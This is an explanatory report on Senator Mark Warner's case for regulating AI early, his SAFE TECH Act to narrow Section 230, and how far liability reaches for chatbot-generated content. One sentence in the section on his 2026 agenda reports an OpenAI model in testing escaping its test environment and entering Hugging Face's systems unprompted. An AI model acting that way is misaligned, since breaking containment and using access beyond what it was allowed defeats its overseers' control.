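# Mark Warner's argument that AI must not repeat social media's regulatory failure

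## What does Warner say Congress got wrong on social media?

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, argues that the US Congress let social media companies grow for two decades without rules, failed to pass rules once the damage was plain, and must not handle artificial intelligence the same way. He has made this comparison since 2023, but his complaint about social media is several years older.

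Before entering politics, Warner worked in the technology business as an early investor in mobile phones and a venture capitalist. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 and was its vice chairman, the senior Democrat, as of November 2026, according to his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). Axios reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) that AI was a defining issue of his 2026 campaign for a fourth term.

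Much of Warner's quarrel with the social media companies concerns Section 230, a provision of a 1996 communications law. It generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. Mollenkamp calls it a liability shield in *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years*. Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a named restaurant gave its customers food poisoning. The restaurant's owner can sue the user but generally cannot sue Facebook. If a newspaper had printed the same words on its letters page, the owner could sue the newspaper.

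In 2019 Warner gave the example of scammers who posed on Facebook as American soldiers and took $360 million from victims in a single year. He said Section 230 prevented both the victims and the soldiers whose names the scammers used from suing Facebook. His SAFE TECH Act, introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would narrow Section 230's protection.

### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the argument that runs through his speeches and interviews goes like this:

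1. Congress let the social media companies build first and left the rules for later.
2. Lawmakers took the harms seriously only after social media had spread through politics and family life.
3. By then the companies were strong enough to stop every serious bill.
4. AI is developing faster than social media did and reaches into more of life.
5. Congress should therefore write rules for AI earlier, before the harms are obvious.

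Warner's claim that Congress let the companies build first is mostly accurate. In an interview with the journalist Franklin Foer, published by Nextgov as *Mark Warner Is Coming for Tech's Too-Powerful* (2018), he recalls the industry's message to legislators as "You policy guys just shouldn't worry".

In the same interview, Warner told Foer that during the Obama years he had already seen his three daughters' near-addiction to their devices, extremists finding one another online, and bots steering political conversation. So at least one senator saw much of the trouble well before Congress took it up. Noticing AI's harms sooner may therefore not be enough, because a legislature can see a problem and still not act on it.

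The claim that companies stopped every bill combines an outcome (the bills failed) with an explanation (the companies were the reason). The outcome is somewhat overstated. When Warner reintroduced the SAFE TECH Act, his co-sponsor Tim Kaine pointed out that Congress had already removed some of the platforms' immunity in sex trafficking cases (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Legislation to Reform Section 230 Reintroduced in the Senate, House*, 2023). By July 2026 the House had also passed the KIDS Act, which covers social media, video games and AI chatbots, according to a PBS NewsHour segment that PBA carried, though passing one chamber does not make a bill law.

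Warner's claims about AI's speed and reach combine observation and prediction. In March 2026 he put unemployment among recent college graduates at about 9%, a figure anyone can check now, and predicted that it would reach 30%. His warning about chatbots is also a prediction. In a campaign newsletter that summer, he told parents worried about social media that they "ain't seen nothing" compared with what chatbots could do to their children.

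The conclusion is a judgment about policy, and it also assumes that rules written before the harms are clear will fit the harms that come. Warner knows this is difficult, and in 2023 he advised colleagues not to get ahead of themselves with proposals that would go too far or look naive. He has since given a cautionary example. A few years ago, the well-meant advice was that everyone should learn to code, and coding jobs were among the first that AI displaced.

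### The same complaint from 2018 to 2026

In a 2018 draft white paper on regulating social media, Warner already treated the costs that large platforms impose on users and society as a priority for technology policy. He made a fuller statement in his keynote at a symposium that PEN America, the writers' organisation, held in Washington on September 17, 2019. Next TV's *Sen. Warner on 'Net Governance* reports the keynote, and PEN America's *Digital Disinformation and the Threat to Democracy* (2019) gives the date. Warner said that for over two decades the United States had followed and promoted "a completely hands-off approach", and had told the world that even small changes would undermine innovation. He said the large platforms were now the only major part of the economy without their own regulator, and that Section 230, which Congress meant to encourage content moderation, had become "a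 shield to do nothing".

Warner mentioned AI only in passing in that speech. He said Facebook had been unprepared for a crudely altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, which was a bad sign for dealing with deepfakes, the far more convincing fabrications that AI makes possible. He also wrongly predicted that the "wild west days of social media" were coming to an end. When the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in March 2026 to mark Section 230's thirtieth anniversary, Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, described the reform debate as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

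In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Warner extended his complaint about social media to AI. In a January television interview published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2023), he still spoke only of social media, and of a harm unrelated to users. He said that by setting no standards, the United States had ceded leadership to the Europeans and to individual states. He made the comparison with AI explicit in May on ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology (Schneider, *Sen. Warner on the RESTRICT Act, AI, Bipartisanship on China*). He said the country had told social media companies to break things and let everyone else sort it out afterwards, that nobody had done so, and that Congress's performance had been "pitiful". He said "we're screwed" if the same happened with AI.

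Warner repeated this criticism more bluntly that autumn. In September, he said in Politico's *Warner on AI regulation* that "our record in social media is a big fat zippo". Speaking at Georgetown University in November, he called Congress "pathetically ineffective", the student newspaper The Hoya reported.

In 2023, Warner used social media as a warning and treated AI as the next case of the same kind. By March 2026, in Big Technology Podcast's *Senator Mark Warner* (2026), he was calling social media "tiny compared to AI". He said of social media bills that "we batted zero", with not even the children's safety bills passed. His concerns about AI included chatbots that may have led young people towards suicide, people falling in love with AI agents, and above all jobs. If he is right about the difference in scale, repeating the mistake would do much more harm. But the social media record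 would also be a weaker guide to what AI rules should contain, since nobody expected Facebook to displace entry-level office workers.

Sen. Mark Warner made this argument most formally in a Senate floor speech on July 21, 2026, the text of which his office published in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He said Congress "largely stood on the sidelines as social media reshaped our politics" and asked about rules only once the problems were obvious. He blames Congress just as harshly in interviews, but there he often adds a point missing from the speech, that the companies favour regulation only until they see a written proposal.

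The speech also placed AI in a longer history. Warner said electricity, the car, the airplane and the internet all succeeded because "over time" the country established rules and public confidence. But rules established over time come after the technology, and he wants to reverse that order for AI. The internet is also an odd example of a success that owed something to government, since he had spent part of 2019 complaining that Washington left it alone.

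### Why the bills failed, in his account

Warner's explanation has barely changed in three years. He told Schneider that the big platforms, including Facebook, Google and Amazon, are "normally in favor in theory" but always have a problem with the written word. In September 2023, just after the heads of the leading AI companies told senators that they wanted guardrails, he raised the same concern about them. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), he doubted that they would support any "when you actually put words on paper".

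Two of Warner's own bills are examples of what he has in mind. The DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences to Online Users Reduction) would have prohibited large platforms from using deceptive interfaces to trick people into handing over personal data. Such interfaces are known as "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a pop-up might have a large bright button for sharing one's contacts, with the option to refuse in faint grey text two menus down.

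The ACCESS Act (Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching) was more ambitious. It would have placed three duties on the largest companies:

- **Portability:** a user could take their data, such as photos and contacts, to another service.
- **Interoperability:** the large platform would have to work with rival ones, much as a person with one email provider can write to a person with another.
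- **Delegation:** a user could appoint a trusted outside service to manage their privacy and account settings.

Warner complained in 2019 that Facebook "faces no competitive pressure", and the ACCESS Act was an attempt to create some. The reasoning was that people stay on a platform they dislike because their friends and photos are there. If leaving were easier, a company that treated its users badly would lose them, and the government would have less to police.

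Neither bill became law. Warner told Schneider that portability and interoperability should have been the easy part, and he listed both, along with dark patterns, among the failures he recalled in March 2026. The two bills are useful evidence because they failed even though neither was mainly about what people may say online, so the free-speech objections that surround Section 230 applied much less to them.

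It is harder to establish whether the companies killed the bills. Warner is well placed to know, but he sponsored the bills, and he has mentioned other causes himself. He told the Big Technology Podcast that members who find a subject too complicated "try to punt". In 2023 he also expected that even a narrow bill would be difficult to pass in a sharply divided Congress.

Warner's most detailed story about a stalled bill has the same ambiguity. The RESTRICT Act of 2023 would have given the Commerce Department more power over technology from foreign adversaries, including the video app TikTok. It had 26 sponsors, evenly split between the parties, and the White House's support. Warner says TikTok, which had spent over $100 million on lobbying, then advertised heavily on television and in the political newsletters, and critics on the left and right attacked the bill. He called most of the criticism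 false, but he was also considering changes to make clear that the bill would not punish individual users, expand government surveillance powers or catch American companies that do business in China. Lobbying may have stopped the bill, or people may have disliked what they thought it allowed.

### From narrow bills to a broad agenda

Warner first concluded from these defeats that he should ask for less. "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs", meaning nothing, he told Politico in September 2023, in POLITICO Tech's *Sen. Mark Warner's big AI idea is to think small*. He wanted Congress to begin with deepfakes in elections and financial markets rather than pass one law covering every risk. He was considering labels for fabricated material and heavier penalties under existing law.

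Warner chose these areas because he thought AI could do enormous damage in them at once. He also saw a potential coalition, which he described on CBS News as an alliance between capitalists, who care about markets, and "small d" democrats, who care about voting. And he thought that Congress, after so many failures, had to show it could pass a binding law. He conceded that a small first step might also be the last, but said he would take that risk.

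Warner had wanted guardrails in place before the 2024 elections, but that did not happen. In July 2026 he was still promising to reintroduce his bill on AI-generated content in financial markets. In March 2026 he said he remained "terrified" for that year's elections, but acknowledged that nobody had yet used deepfakes on a massive scale.

In the same March interview, he began to sound impatient with his own method. He said his bills to measure job losses, set up a commission on the future economy and protect financial markets were thoughtful but "small incremental steps" at a moment that might call for something much bigger. Four months later he introduced six bills in one day, on subjects from data centres to the testing of advanced models. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) presented the package as the product of years of work.

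The reason Warner gave most often was speed. He told reporters that week that the disruption was accelerating "even beyond what the proponents thought" six or nine months earlier (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package*). He also pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model under internal testing broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing it to. "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill" of technology executives, he said. In the floor speech, he drew on his intelligence work to argue that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognise a threat but wait for the crisis before acting.

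Warner also fears that if Congress does nothing, populists of the left and right will join forces and stop AI clumsily. He has rejected a moratorium on data centres. But he has warned AI companies that ignoring Washington, which worked well for social media platforms, "could bite them" this time, because people are afraid of losing their jobs and angry about data centres being built near their homes.

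None of this answers the worry that Congress will pass nothing, because faster technology makes a law more urgent without making sixty senators more likely to vote for it. Warner's package is a partial reply. In 2023 he warned against putting every risk into a single law, and with six separate bills, some can pass even if others fail. The narrow approach had also not produced the financial markets law he wanted, so he was giving up less than it might seem.

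By September 24, Warner thought the mood had changed. He told Virginia reporters that he had "a basket full of legislation" and that "it feels like this issue has arrived" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He was about to ask the Senate to pass a new AI testing bill without a vote. Any one senator can block such a request, and he expected it to fail. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected the following week (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

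## What would the SAFE TECH Act change, and why is it opposed?

The SAFE TECH Act is Warner's attempt to fix part of what he thinks Congress got wrong on social media. It would remove Section 230's protection in certain kinds of lawsuits, so that people harmed through an online service could more often sue the company. It would not create a regulator or ban any content.

Section 230 has a rule on who counts as a publisher and a separate provision that protects a service when it takes down material it finds objectionable. *The SAFE TECH Act Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, gives the example that YouTube can remove videos claiming the 2020 presidential election was fraudulent without fear of a lawsuit from the people who posted them. The bill mainly rewrites the publisher rule, though some of it also affects the removal provision.

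### The text, clause by clause

The publisher rule now covers "any information" that someone else provides. The first edit in the 2023 version of the U.S. Senate's *SAFE TECH Act* would change this to "any speech". Warner's office complains that courts have stretched "information" to include commercial activity and other conduct online. Goldman (2021), a law professor at Santa Clara University and a critic of the bill, asked in *Comments on the “SAFE TECH” Act* when information would not count as speech. The bill does not define speech, so judges would have to decide.

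The payment clause would remove the publisher rule's protection from a service that "has accepted payment to make the speech available" or that created or funded the speech, even in part. Section 230 already excludes content that a service helps to create, but courts usually ask whether the service contributed to what made the content unlawful. Goldman expects them to read the new wording more broadly. The word "funded" would also reverse some past results. In one early case, AOL escaped liability for a column by Matt Drudge even though it paid him a substantial licence fee. Under the bill, AOL could not have used Section 230.

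The bill would also make the defendant prove that it qualifies for protection. The defendant would have to show that, more likely than not, it provides or uses an online service and the plaintiff is treating it as the publisher of someone else's speech.

Under the injunction clause, a service could not cite the publisher rule if a victim asked a court to make it take down or restrict material "likely to cause irreparable harm", meaning harm that money cannot put right. A service that obeyed the order would be safe from lawsuits over the removal.

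Finally, the bill lists five kinds of claim that Section 230 would no longer limit. The table pairs the sponsors' reasons, taken from the FAQ and other material Warner's office published, with questions Goldman raised.

| Kind of claim | What the sponsors have in mind | What Goldman asks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Job advertisements that a platform steers towards one racial group | Could users whose hateful posts a platform removed also sue? |
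| Antitrust | A dominant platform that shuts out competitors | Does this include the looser claim of unfair competition? |
| Stalking, harassment and intimidation | Abusers who target people over race, sex or another listed trait | Does the list of traits limit stalking claims, or only intimidation claims? |
| Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over violations of international law | Survivors of the Rohingya genocide suing an American platform | Why give foreigners a stronger claim than Americans have? |
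| Wrongful death | Families of people killed in violence that a platform helped to enable | Does this cover every case involving a death, or only claims with that label? |

The bill's wording supports Goldman's question about discrimination. These five exemptions begin "Nothing in this section", so they override both the removal provision and the publisher rule. A user whose posts a platform deleted could allege discrimination, and the platform could not use Section 230 as a defense. The user would still have to win under discrimination law.

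After two years of criticism, the sponsors reintroduced the U.S. Senate's *SAFE TECH Act* of 2021 almost word for word in 2023. They rephrased the injunction clause slightly but did not change the meaning of the disputed passages.

### A victim of a scam advertisement

Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler after seeing it advertised on Facebook. The toy that arrived looked completely different, and the seller, in China, would not refund her. Another user, Christopher Calise, paid for a car engine kit that never came. They sued Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging that it courted Chinese advertisers while knowing that nearly 30% of those advertisers' ads broke at least one Meta policy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on their case in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024).

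Under current law, whether Section 230 protects a company depends on where the company's duty comes from. The court rejected Groschen's negligence claim, along with the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because all three concerned how Meta handled other people's advertisements, which is what publishers do. But Meta had also promised in its terms of service to combat harmful conduct, and Section 230 does not excuse a company from keeping its own promises, so the contract claims could continue. They survived another challenge in September 2025, though the judge permanently dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users, according to *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads* (Atkins, 2025).

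Under the SAFE TECH Act, Section 230 would not bar Groschen's negligence claim either, because Meta took money to show the advertisement.

She would then have to win an ordinary lawsuit by showing that Meta owed her a duty of care and failed in it, that this failure caused her loss, and how much she lost. The First Amendment would still apply. It generally requires that a distributor have some level of knowledge before a court can hold it liable for someone else's speech, as Savage, Kumar and Rosenfeld (2021) point out in *Senators Propose Substantial Revisions to Section 230's Protections for Online Providers*, an analysis for the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

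It can be difficult to prove that a platform knew an advertisement was fraudulent. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California on a stock scam, whose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show well-known financial figures. The judge let negligence and fraud claims proceed under present law because the victims alleged that Meta's own AI tools had generated some of the false statements. He accepted that general awareness of fraud on a platform would not normally be enough to show knowledge. But one advertisement was for daily returns of 30 to 40%, and he thought a jury could infer that Meta knew such absurd advertisements were fraudulent when they passed its review. Tushnet points out that the more ridiculous an advertisement is, the harder it is for victims to show that they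 reasonably relied on it. A toy advertisement is easy for both Groschen and Meta to believe, so reasonable reliance is easier to show but Meta's knowledge is harder to prove.

The two cases are also the best argument for some kind of payment clause. Groschen and Calise kept their contract claims but lost on negligence, while the stock scam victims kept their negligence claims but lost on contract. A victim's chances now depend on how the scammer made the advertisement and how a judge reads the terms of service. Under the bill, the court would ask whether the platform accepted payment for the advertisement, which is simpler and closer to what bothers people about scam advertising.

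### The sponsors and their supporters

In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hirono, Klobuchar Announce the SAFE TECH Act to Reform Section 230* (2021), the bill's sponsors wrote that Section 230 would no longer be a "categorical bar" to victims' claims. They said victims would still face "steep obstacles" and that the changes "do not subject platforms to strict liability", which is liability without proof of fault.

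That reassurance is accurate, and it answers anyone who thinks the bill would make Facebook responsible for every post, but it does little to show whether the change is small. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, pointed out in *Now It's The Democrats Turn To Destroy The Open Internet* that the same reassurance would hold if Congress repealed Section 230 entirely, because repeal would not make anyone liable either.

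The sponsors' most vivid example is a campaign of impersonation and harassment on the dating service Grindr (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *The SAFE TECH Act*). They say Grindr used Section 230 to avoid having to act, even under a court injunction. Masnick blames the police, who he says ignored the victim, Matthew Herrick, for too long before arresting his former partner (Techdirt, *Senator Mark Warner Doesn't Seem To Understand Even The Very Basic Fundamentals*). He may be right about the police, but an enforceable order against Grindr could still have helped Herrick while he waited for them to act.

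Civil rights groups' reasons for supporting the bill match particular clauses. Lisa Cylar Barrett of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund was concerned about discrimination in housing and employment, where platforms' targeting can limit who sees an advertisement. Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse, said courts had read Section 230 so generously that companies could profit from "irreparable injury" without consequences. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League gave qualified support when Warner reintroduced the bill in 2023, saying he looked forward to helping the senators "refine this legislation", according to Warner's office.

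### Who counts as paid?

The payment clause has drawn the most criticism, because it does not specify who pays or what kind of service they are buying. Masnick argued that it would remove protection from all web hosting, since customers pay hosts to put their sites online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited the hosting company GoDaddy, and Goldman named WordPress, Dropbox and Amazon's cloud business. Common Dreams (2021) quoted a campaigner named Greer, who added Patreon and Bandcamp, which artists use to earn money from fans. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made a narrower complaint in a statement that warns about online marketplaces such as Etsy but does not mention web hosts.

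Warner's office confirms that the clause covers marketplace listings as well as advertisements, so there is no real dispute on that point. Its FAQ does not settle whether the clause also covers hosting. According to Masnick, when the reporter Issie Lapowsky raised the clause's breadth in a 2021 interview, Warner said people should debate such matters around conference tables, then turned to the case of Armslist, a website for gun sales.

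The bill's wording supports the critics on hosting. A company that charges $10 a month to host a website has accepted payment to make speech available. If the website's owner libelled a neighbour, the host could lose its protection even though it had no part in the writing. Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service that a court held responsible for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. Prodigy charged its customers, so Masnick argues that the bill would have denied it protection.

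The critics' argument is weaker for paid accounts. Masnick said that Facebook would lose protection if it sold ad-free subscriptions, but a person who pays to avoid advertisements is not obviously paying to make anyone's speech available. The argument is stronger for subscriber-only newspaper comments, an example from EFF, but still not clear-cut.

Better drafting could settle much of this. Congress could limit the clause to payments advertisers make to place ads. Senator Brian Schatz's Internet PACT Act, another Section 230 bill from 2023, exempts internet infrastructure companies entirely, according to *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025).

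Even a narrower clause would have drawbacks. Goldman thinks platforms would need a person to check each advertisement, which would raise prices and hurt small publishers more than Google or Facebook. EFF adds that the many companies between an advertiser and a web page, which often trade the space in a split second, might all lose protection. These are objections to the policy itself, and the sponsors could reasonably reply that somebody should be checking for scams.

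### The cost of reaching the merits

Section 230 is valuable to companies partly because it can end a lawsuit early. A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to decide whether the case could succeed if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. If the complaint is plainly about someone else's post, the judge usually dismisses it at this stage, before the expense of gathering evidence. Masnick estimates that a case that reaches a jury costs at least a million dollars. He says Techdirt was sued over other people's words, and that under Warner's bill the case would almost certainly have bankrupted it. Carl Szabo, the general counsel of NetChoice, warned that companies would keep some protection only after "expensive, multi-year litigation".

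The clause that makes the defendant prove its case is less new than its many critics suggest. Courts already treat Section 230 as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to establish. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule in Groschen's case and still upheld the early dismissal of her negligence claim. The bill does not expressly forbid early dismissal, although Savage and colleagues wrote that it would.

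Goldman accepts that the clause largely restates existing law. But he worries that the new wording might persuade some judges to wait, because a company cannot prove anything with evidence on a motion to dismiss. He also expects plaintiffs to allege routinely that the platform created or funded the post, whether or not it did, because that would raise a factual dispute the judge could not resolve at the start. This objection is more convincing, and it arises from the combined effect of two clauses.

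Warner's own defence of the clause suggests that longer cases are part of its purpose. In the interview with Lapowsky, he objected to companies using Section 230 "up front, before you even get to the merits". A lawsuit is worth bringing for a victim like Groschen only if it can reach the merits, but litigating that far may put a small website out of business even when the claim against it is baseless.

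Warner's office calls the worry about small companies "gravely exaggerated". It argues that lawyers seldom sue them because there is little money to win, and that many states now penalise frivolous lawsuits, including through anti-SLAPP laws, which target suits meant to silence critics. But some plaintiffs want something other than money. A restaurant owner may get a bad review removed simply because the review site can't afford a lawsuit. Masnick guesses that anti-SLAPP laws are available in at most a fifth of the cases that deserve them. The bill has no exemption for small services, so their protection would depend on state law and on whether plaintiffs choose to sue.

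### Would platforms remove lawful posts?

A cautious company will delete a post if keeping it can bring an expensive lawsuit and deleting it costs almost nothing. Masnick doubts that the #MeToo movement could have happened under the bill, because powerful men would have sued the platforms that carried the accusations.

The injunction clause covers material likely to cause irreparable harm, even if the material is legal. Reason's *The SAFE TECH Act Is Anything but Safe* notes that such harm can include damage to someone's reputation. EFF gives the example of a lawyer who sued over a bad Yelp review. The reviewer did not defend the case, so the lawyer won by default and the judge ordered the review's removal without deciding whether it was defamatory. Section 230 prevented the court from making Yelp take the review down, but Warner's bill would remove that protection.

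Savage and colleagues go further and suggest that a person need only request an injunction to get around Section 230, even when the content is lawful. They are right about Section 230, but a court would not have to grant the injunction. The plaintiff would still need a legal claim, and the First Amendment restricts orders against lawful speech. However, a platform has to pay to make those arguments. The bill protects a service that complies with an order but gives no similar help to one that defends a lawful post.

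Warner's office replies that threats and intimidation already silence women and racial minorities by driving them off social media, and that the bill lets victims hold platforms accountable for "deliberate inaction or product design decisions". The first point is serious because a rule that keeps every post up can also reduce the number of people who speak. The second describes the bill too narrowly, since its text does not limit lawsuits to deliberate inaction or poor design.

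Both the sponsors and the critics of the SAFE TECH Act expect it to make platforms remove more posts. The sponsors want platforms to remove more stalking and harassment. The critics doubt that companies handling enormous numbers of posts would remove only that material, and the bill gives companies little reason to avoid removing other posts.

### The bill's record, and a proposal to repeal Section 230

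Warner, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar announced the SAFE TECH Act on February 5, 2021. Representatives McEachin and Castor introduced it in the House, the Augusta Free Press reported. On February 28, 2023, Warner reintroduced the bill with Tim Kaine and Richard Blumenthal as additional sponsors, while Castor and Mike Levin introduced the House version. Neither 2023 bill got out of committee. When Vinals Musquera and colleagues updated their list in October 2025, it included no new version in the Congress that began that January. But a May 2025 press release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) still named the act among his technology bills.

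By then some senators wanted to go much further. In December 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. The delay is meant as a threat, and Blumenthal's message to companies was "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever" (Office of Sen. Dick Durbin, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025).

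The ten sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) include Klobuchar and Blumenthal, two of Warner's closest allies on the subject, who both sponsored his own bill. Warner is not a sponsor, and the list in *S. 3546*, kept by the data site Quiver Quantitative, still did not include him in June 2026. His absence does not show that he opposes repeal, since senators often vote for bills they have not sponsored.

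In February 2026, EFF criticised the repeal bill for not providing a legal standard to replace Section 230, which would leave courts to develop one case by case. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the following month, senators appeared sceptical of full repeal and more interested in targeted changes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Warner says he has been offering a targeted change since 2021, but he would probably have to rewrite the payment clause before his critics agreed that it was targeted.

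## Who should be liable for content that AI generates?

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects an online service from lawsuits over material that someone else supplied. A chatbot such as ChatGPT generates its answers, and the law does not make clear whether the company that runs it can claim the same protection.

Immunity under Section 230 depends largely on who counts as an "information content provider". The law defines this as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing a piece of content, and that party has no immunity for it. A piece of content can have more than one provider.

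When a Facebook user falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its customers, the user is the "information content provider" under Section 230, so the owner can at least sue the user. But if a customer asks a chatbot whether the restaurant is safe and the chatbot invents the poisoning, the customer has only asked a question, and nobody else wrote the accusation. If Section 230 protected the chatbot's developer, the owner would have no one to sue.

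### Did the company create the answer?

Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, think it does not protect generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Cox argues that a service has no immunity for content it helped create. When ChatGPT creates something illegal, he said, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*.

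Jess Miers, who writes about internet law, reached the opposite conclusion. She points out that courts have held that Section 230 protects the short summaries of web pages in Google's search results, which Google's software produces from a user's query and other people's pages. A chatbot also works from a user's prompt and text that other people wrote, so she argues that its output may qualify too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same comparison in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. R Street also thinks it would be unfair to hold OpenAI liable if someone tricked ChatGPT into explaining why the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and then published the result, because that person intended the libel.

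The comparison with search results works well when a chatbot repeats what a web page said, but badly when it invents an accusation that no page contained. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes this distinction, and cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, which does not excuse them from libel. Interviewed for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School similarly said that immunity often survives when AI pulls out quotations or sources, but that chatbot answers look more like "authored speech". R Street's example is a fair objection to blaming the developer for everything, but it does not apply to the customer who asked about the restaurant, because that customer did not trick anyone.

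### What courts have decided

No American court has settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. The law firm Crowell & Moring still treated the question as new in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026).

The closest rulings concern stock scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Judge Richard Seeborg decided two such cases on the same day in March 2026. In one, Section 230 did not block the victims' case because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the false statements. Seeborg pointed to a test, which Tushnet describes, in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added its own line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a proven system. In the other case, the victims complained that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 defeated their claim. Under Seeborg's approach, Section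 230 protects Meta when its software promotes a scammer's words but not when the software writes new ones.

The first group's success lasted less than three months. In June, Seeborg dismissed their case too, because a 1998 federal law blocks state-law suits of this kind over false statements that lead people to buy shares. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the victims had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to write the false statements, and that the same allegation brought their case under the 1998 law. Someone suing over a chatbot's libel would not face that obstacle, but would face others.

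OpenAI and Google have both fought chatbot libel cases without relying on Section 230. OpenAI won its case in Georgia in May 2025, after ChatGPT falsely connected a radio host named Walters to an embezzlement scheme. It argued that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as fact. Google's case is ongoing. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it over 22 statements from 2025, including invented rape accusations and a false criminal record. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice. The judge rejected all three arguments in July 2026. Adams (2026) wrote in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law."

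Actual malice is the hardest of these for a public figure to prove. Starbuck must eventually show that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. He says Google's legal department received two written complaints from him before the first of the 22 statements. In the Georgia case, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Adams applied a lenient test that asks only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed. Still, the two cases suggest that a developer is most exposed to liability once someone has warned it, and that a public figure may well lose even if Section 230 does not block the claim.

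Character.AI did not claim Section 230 as a defence, which Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on a lawsuit against the chatbot company, told Nolan was "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably not valid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI's choice not to use it was more tactical, because OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a damaging precedent. Both explanations imply that the companies doubt the defence would succeed, though Google may yet raise it.

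Appeals courts may also take longer to answer this question now. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. A California developer that loses on Section 230 will therefore usually have to settle or fight the rest of the case before it can appeal.

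In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in the AI answers above its search results, Techdirt reported in July 2026. The court treated the answers as Google's own content because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The ruling has no force in America, but its reasoning is close to Cox's.

### Warner's remark and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

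In September 2023 Warner told Politico that even Section 230's "biggest advocates" in Congress "don't expect Section 230 to carry over to AI". He was reporting what colleagues had told him about existing law, and did not say who he thought should be liable. He also had ideas at the time about heavier penalties for AI deepfakes, but did not specify whether the company or the user would face them.

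In June 2023, two other senators, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who co-sponsored Warner's SAFE TECH Act, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed the publisher protection for any claim or charge involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. Hawley's office explained in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that people could then have sued AI companies in state or federal court. The law firm Proskauer noted that services would have kept their separate protection for taking down objectionable material.

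Critics thought the bill defined generative AI too broadly, so that it could cover an ordinary website with an AI feature. A social network that offered to polish users' posts might lose its protection for the polished ones, even if the AI had changed only the punctuation. Above the Law also asked why Congress needed the bill if Section 230 already excluded AI. The sponsors described the bill as a clarification, which was a reasonable answer because a clear rule would spare victims years of argument.

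On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). Hawley's June and December 2023 announcements name Blumenthal as his partner and do not mention Warner.

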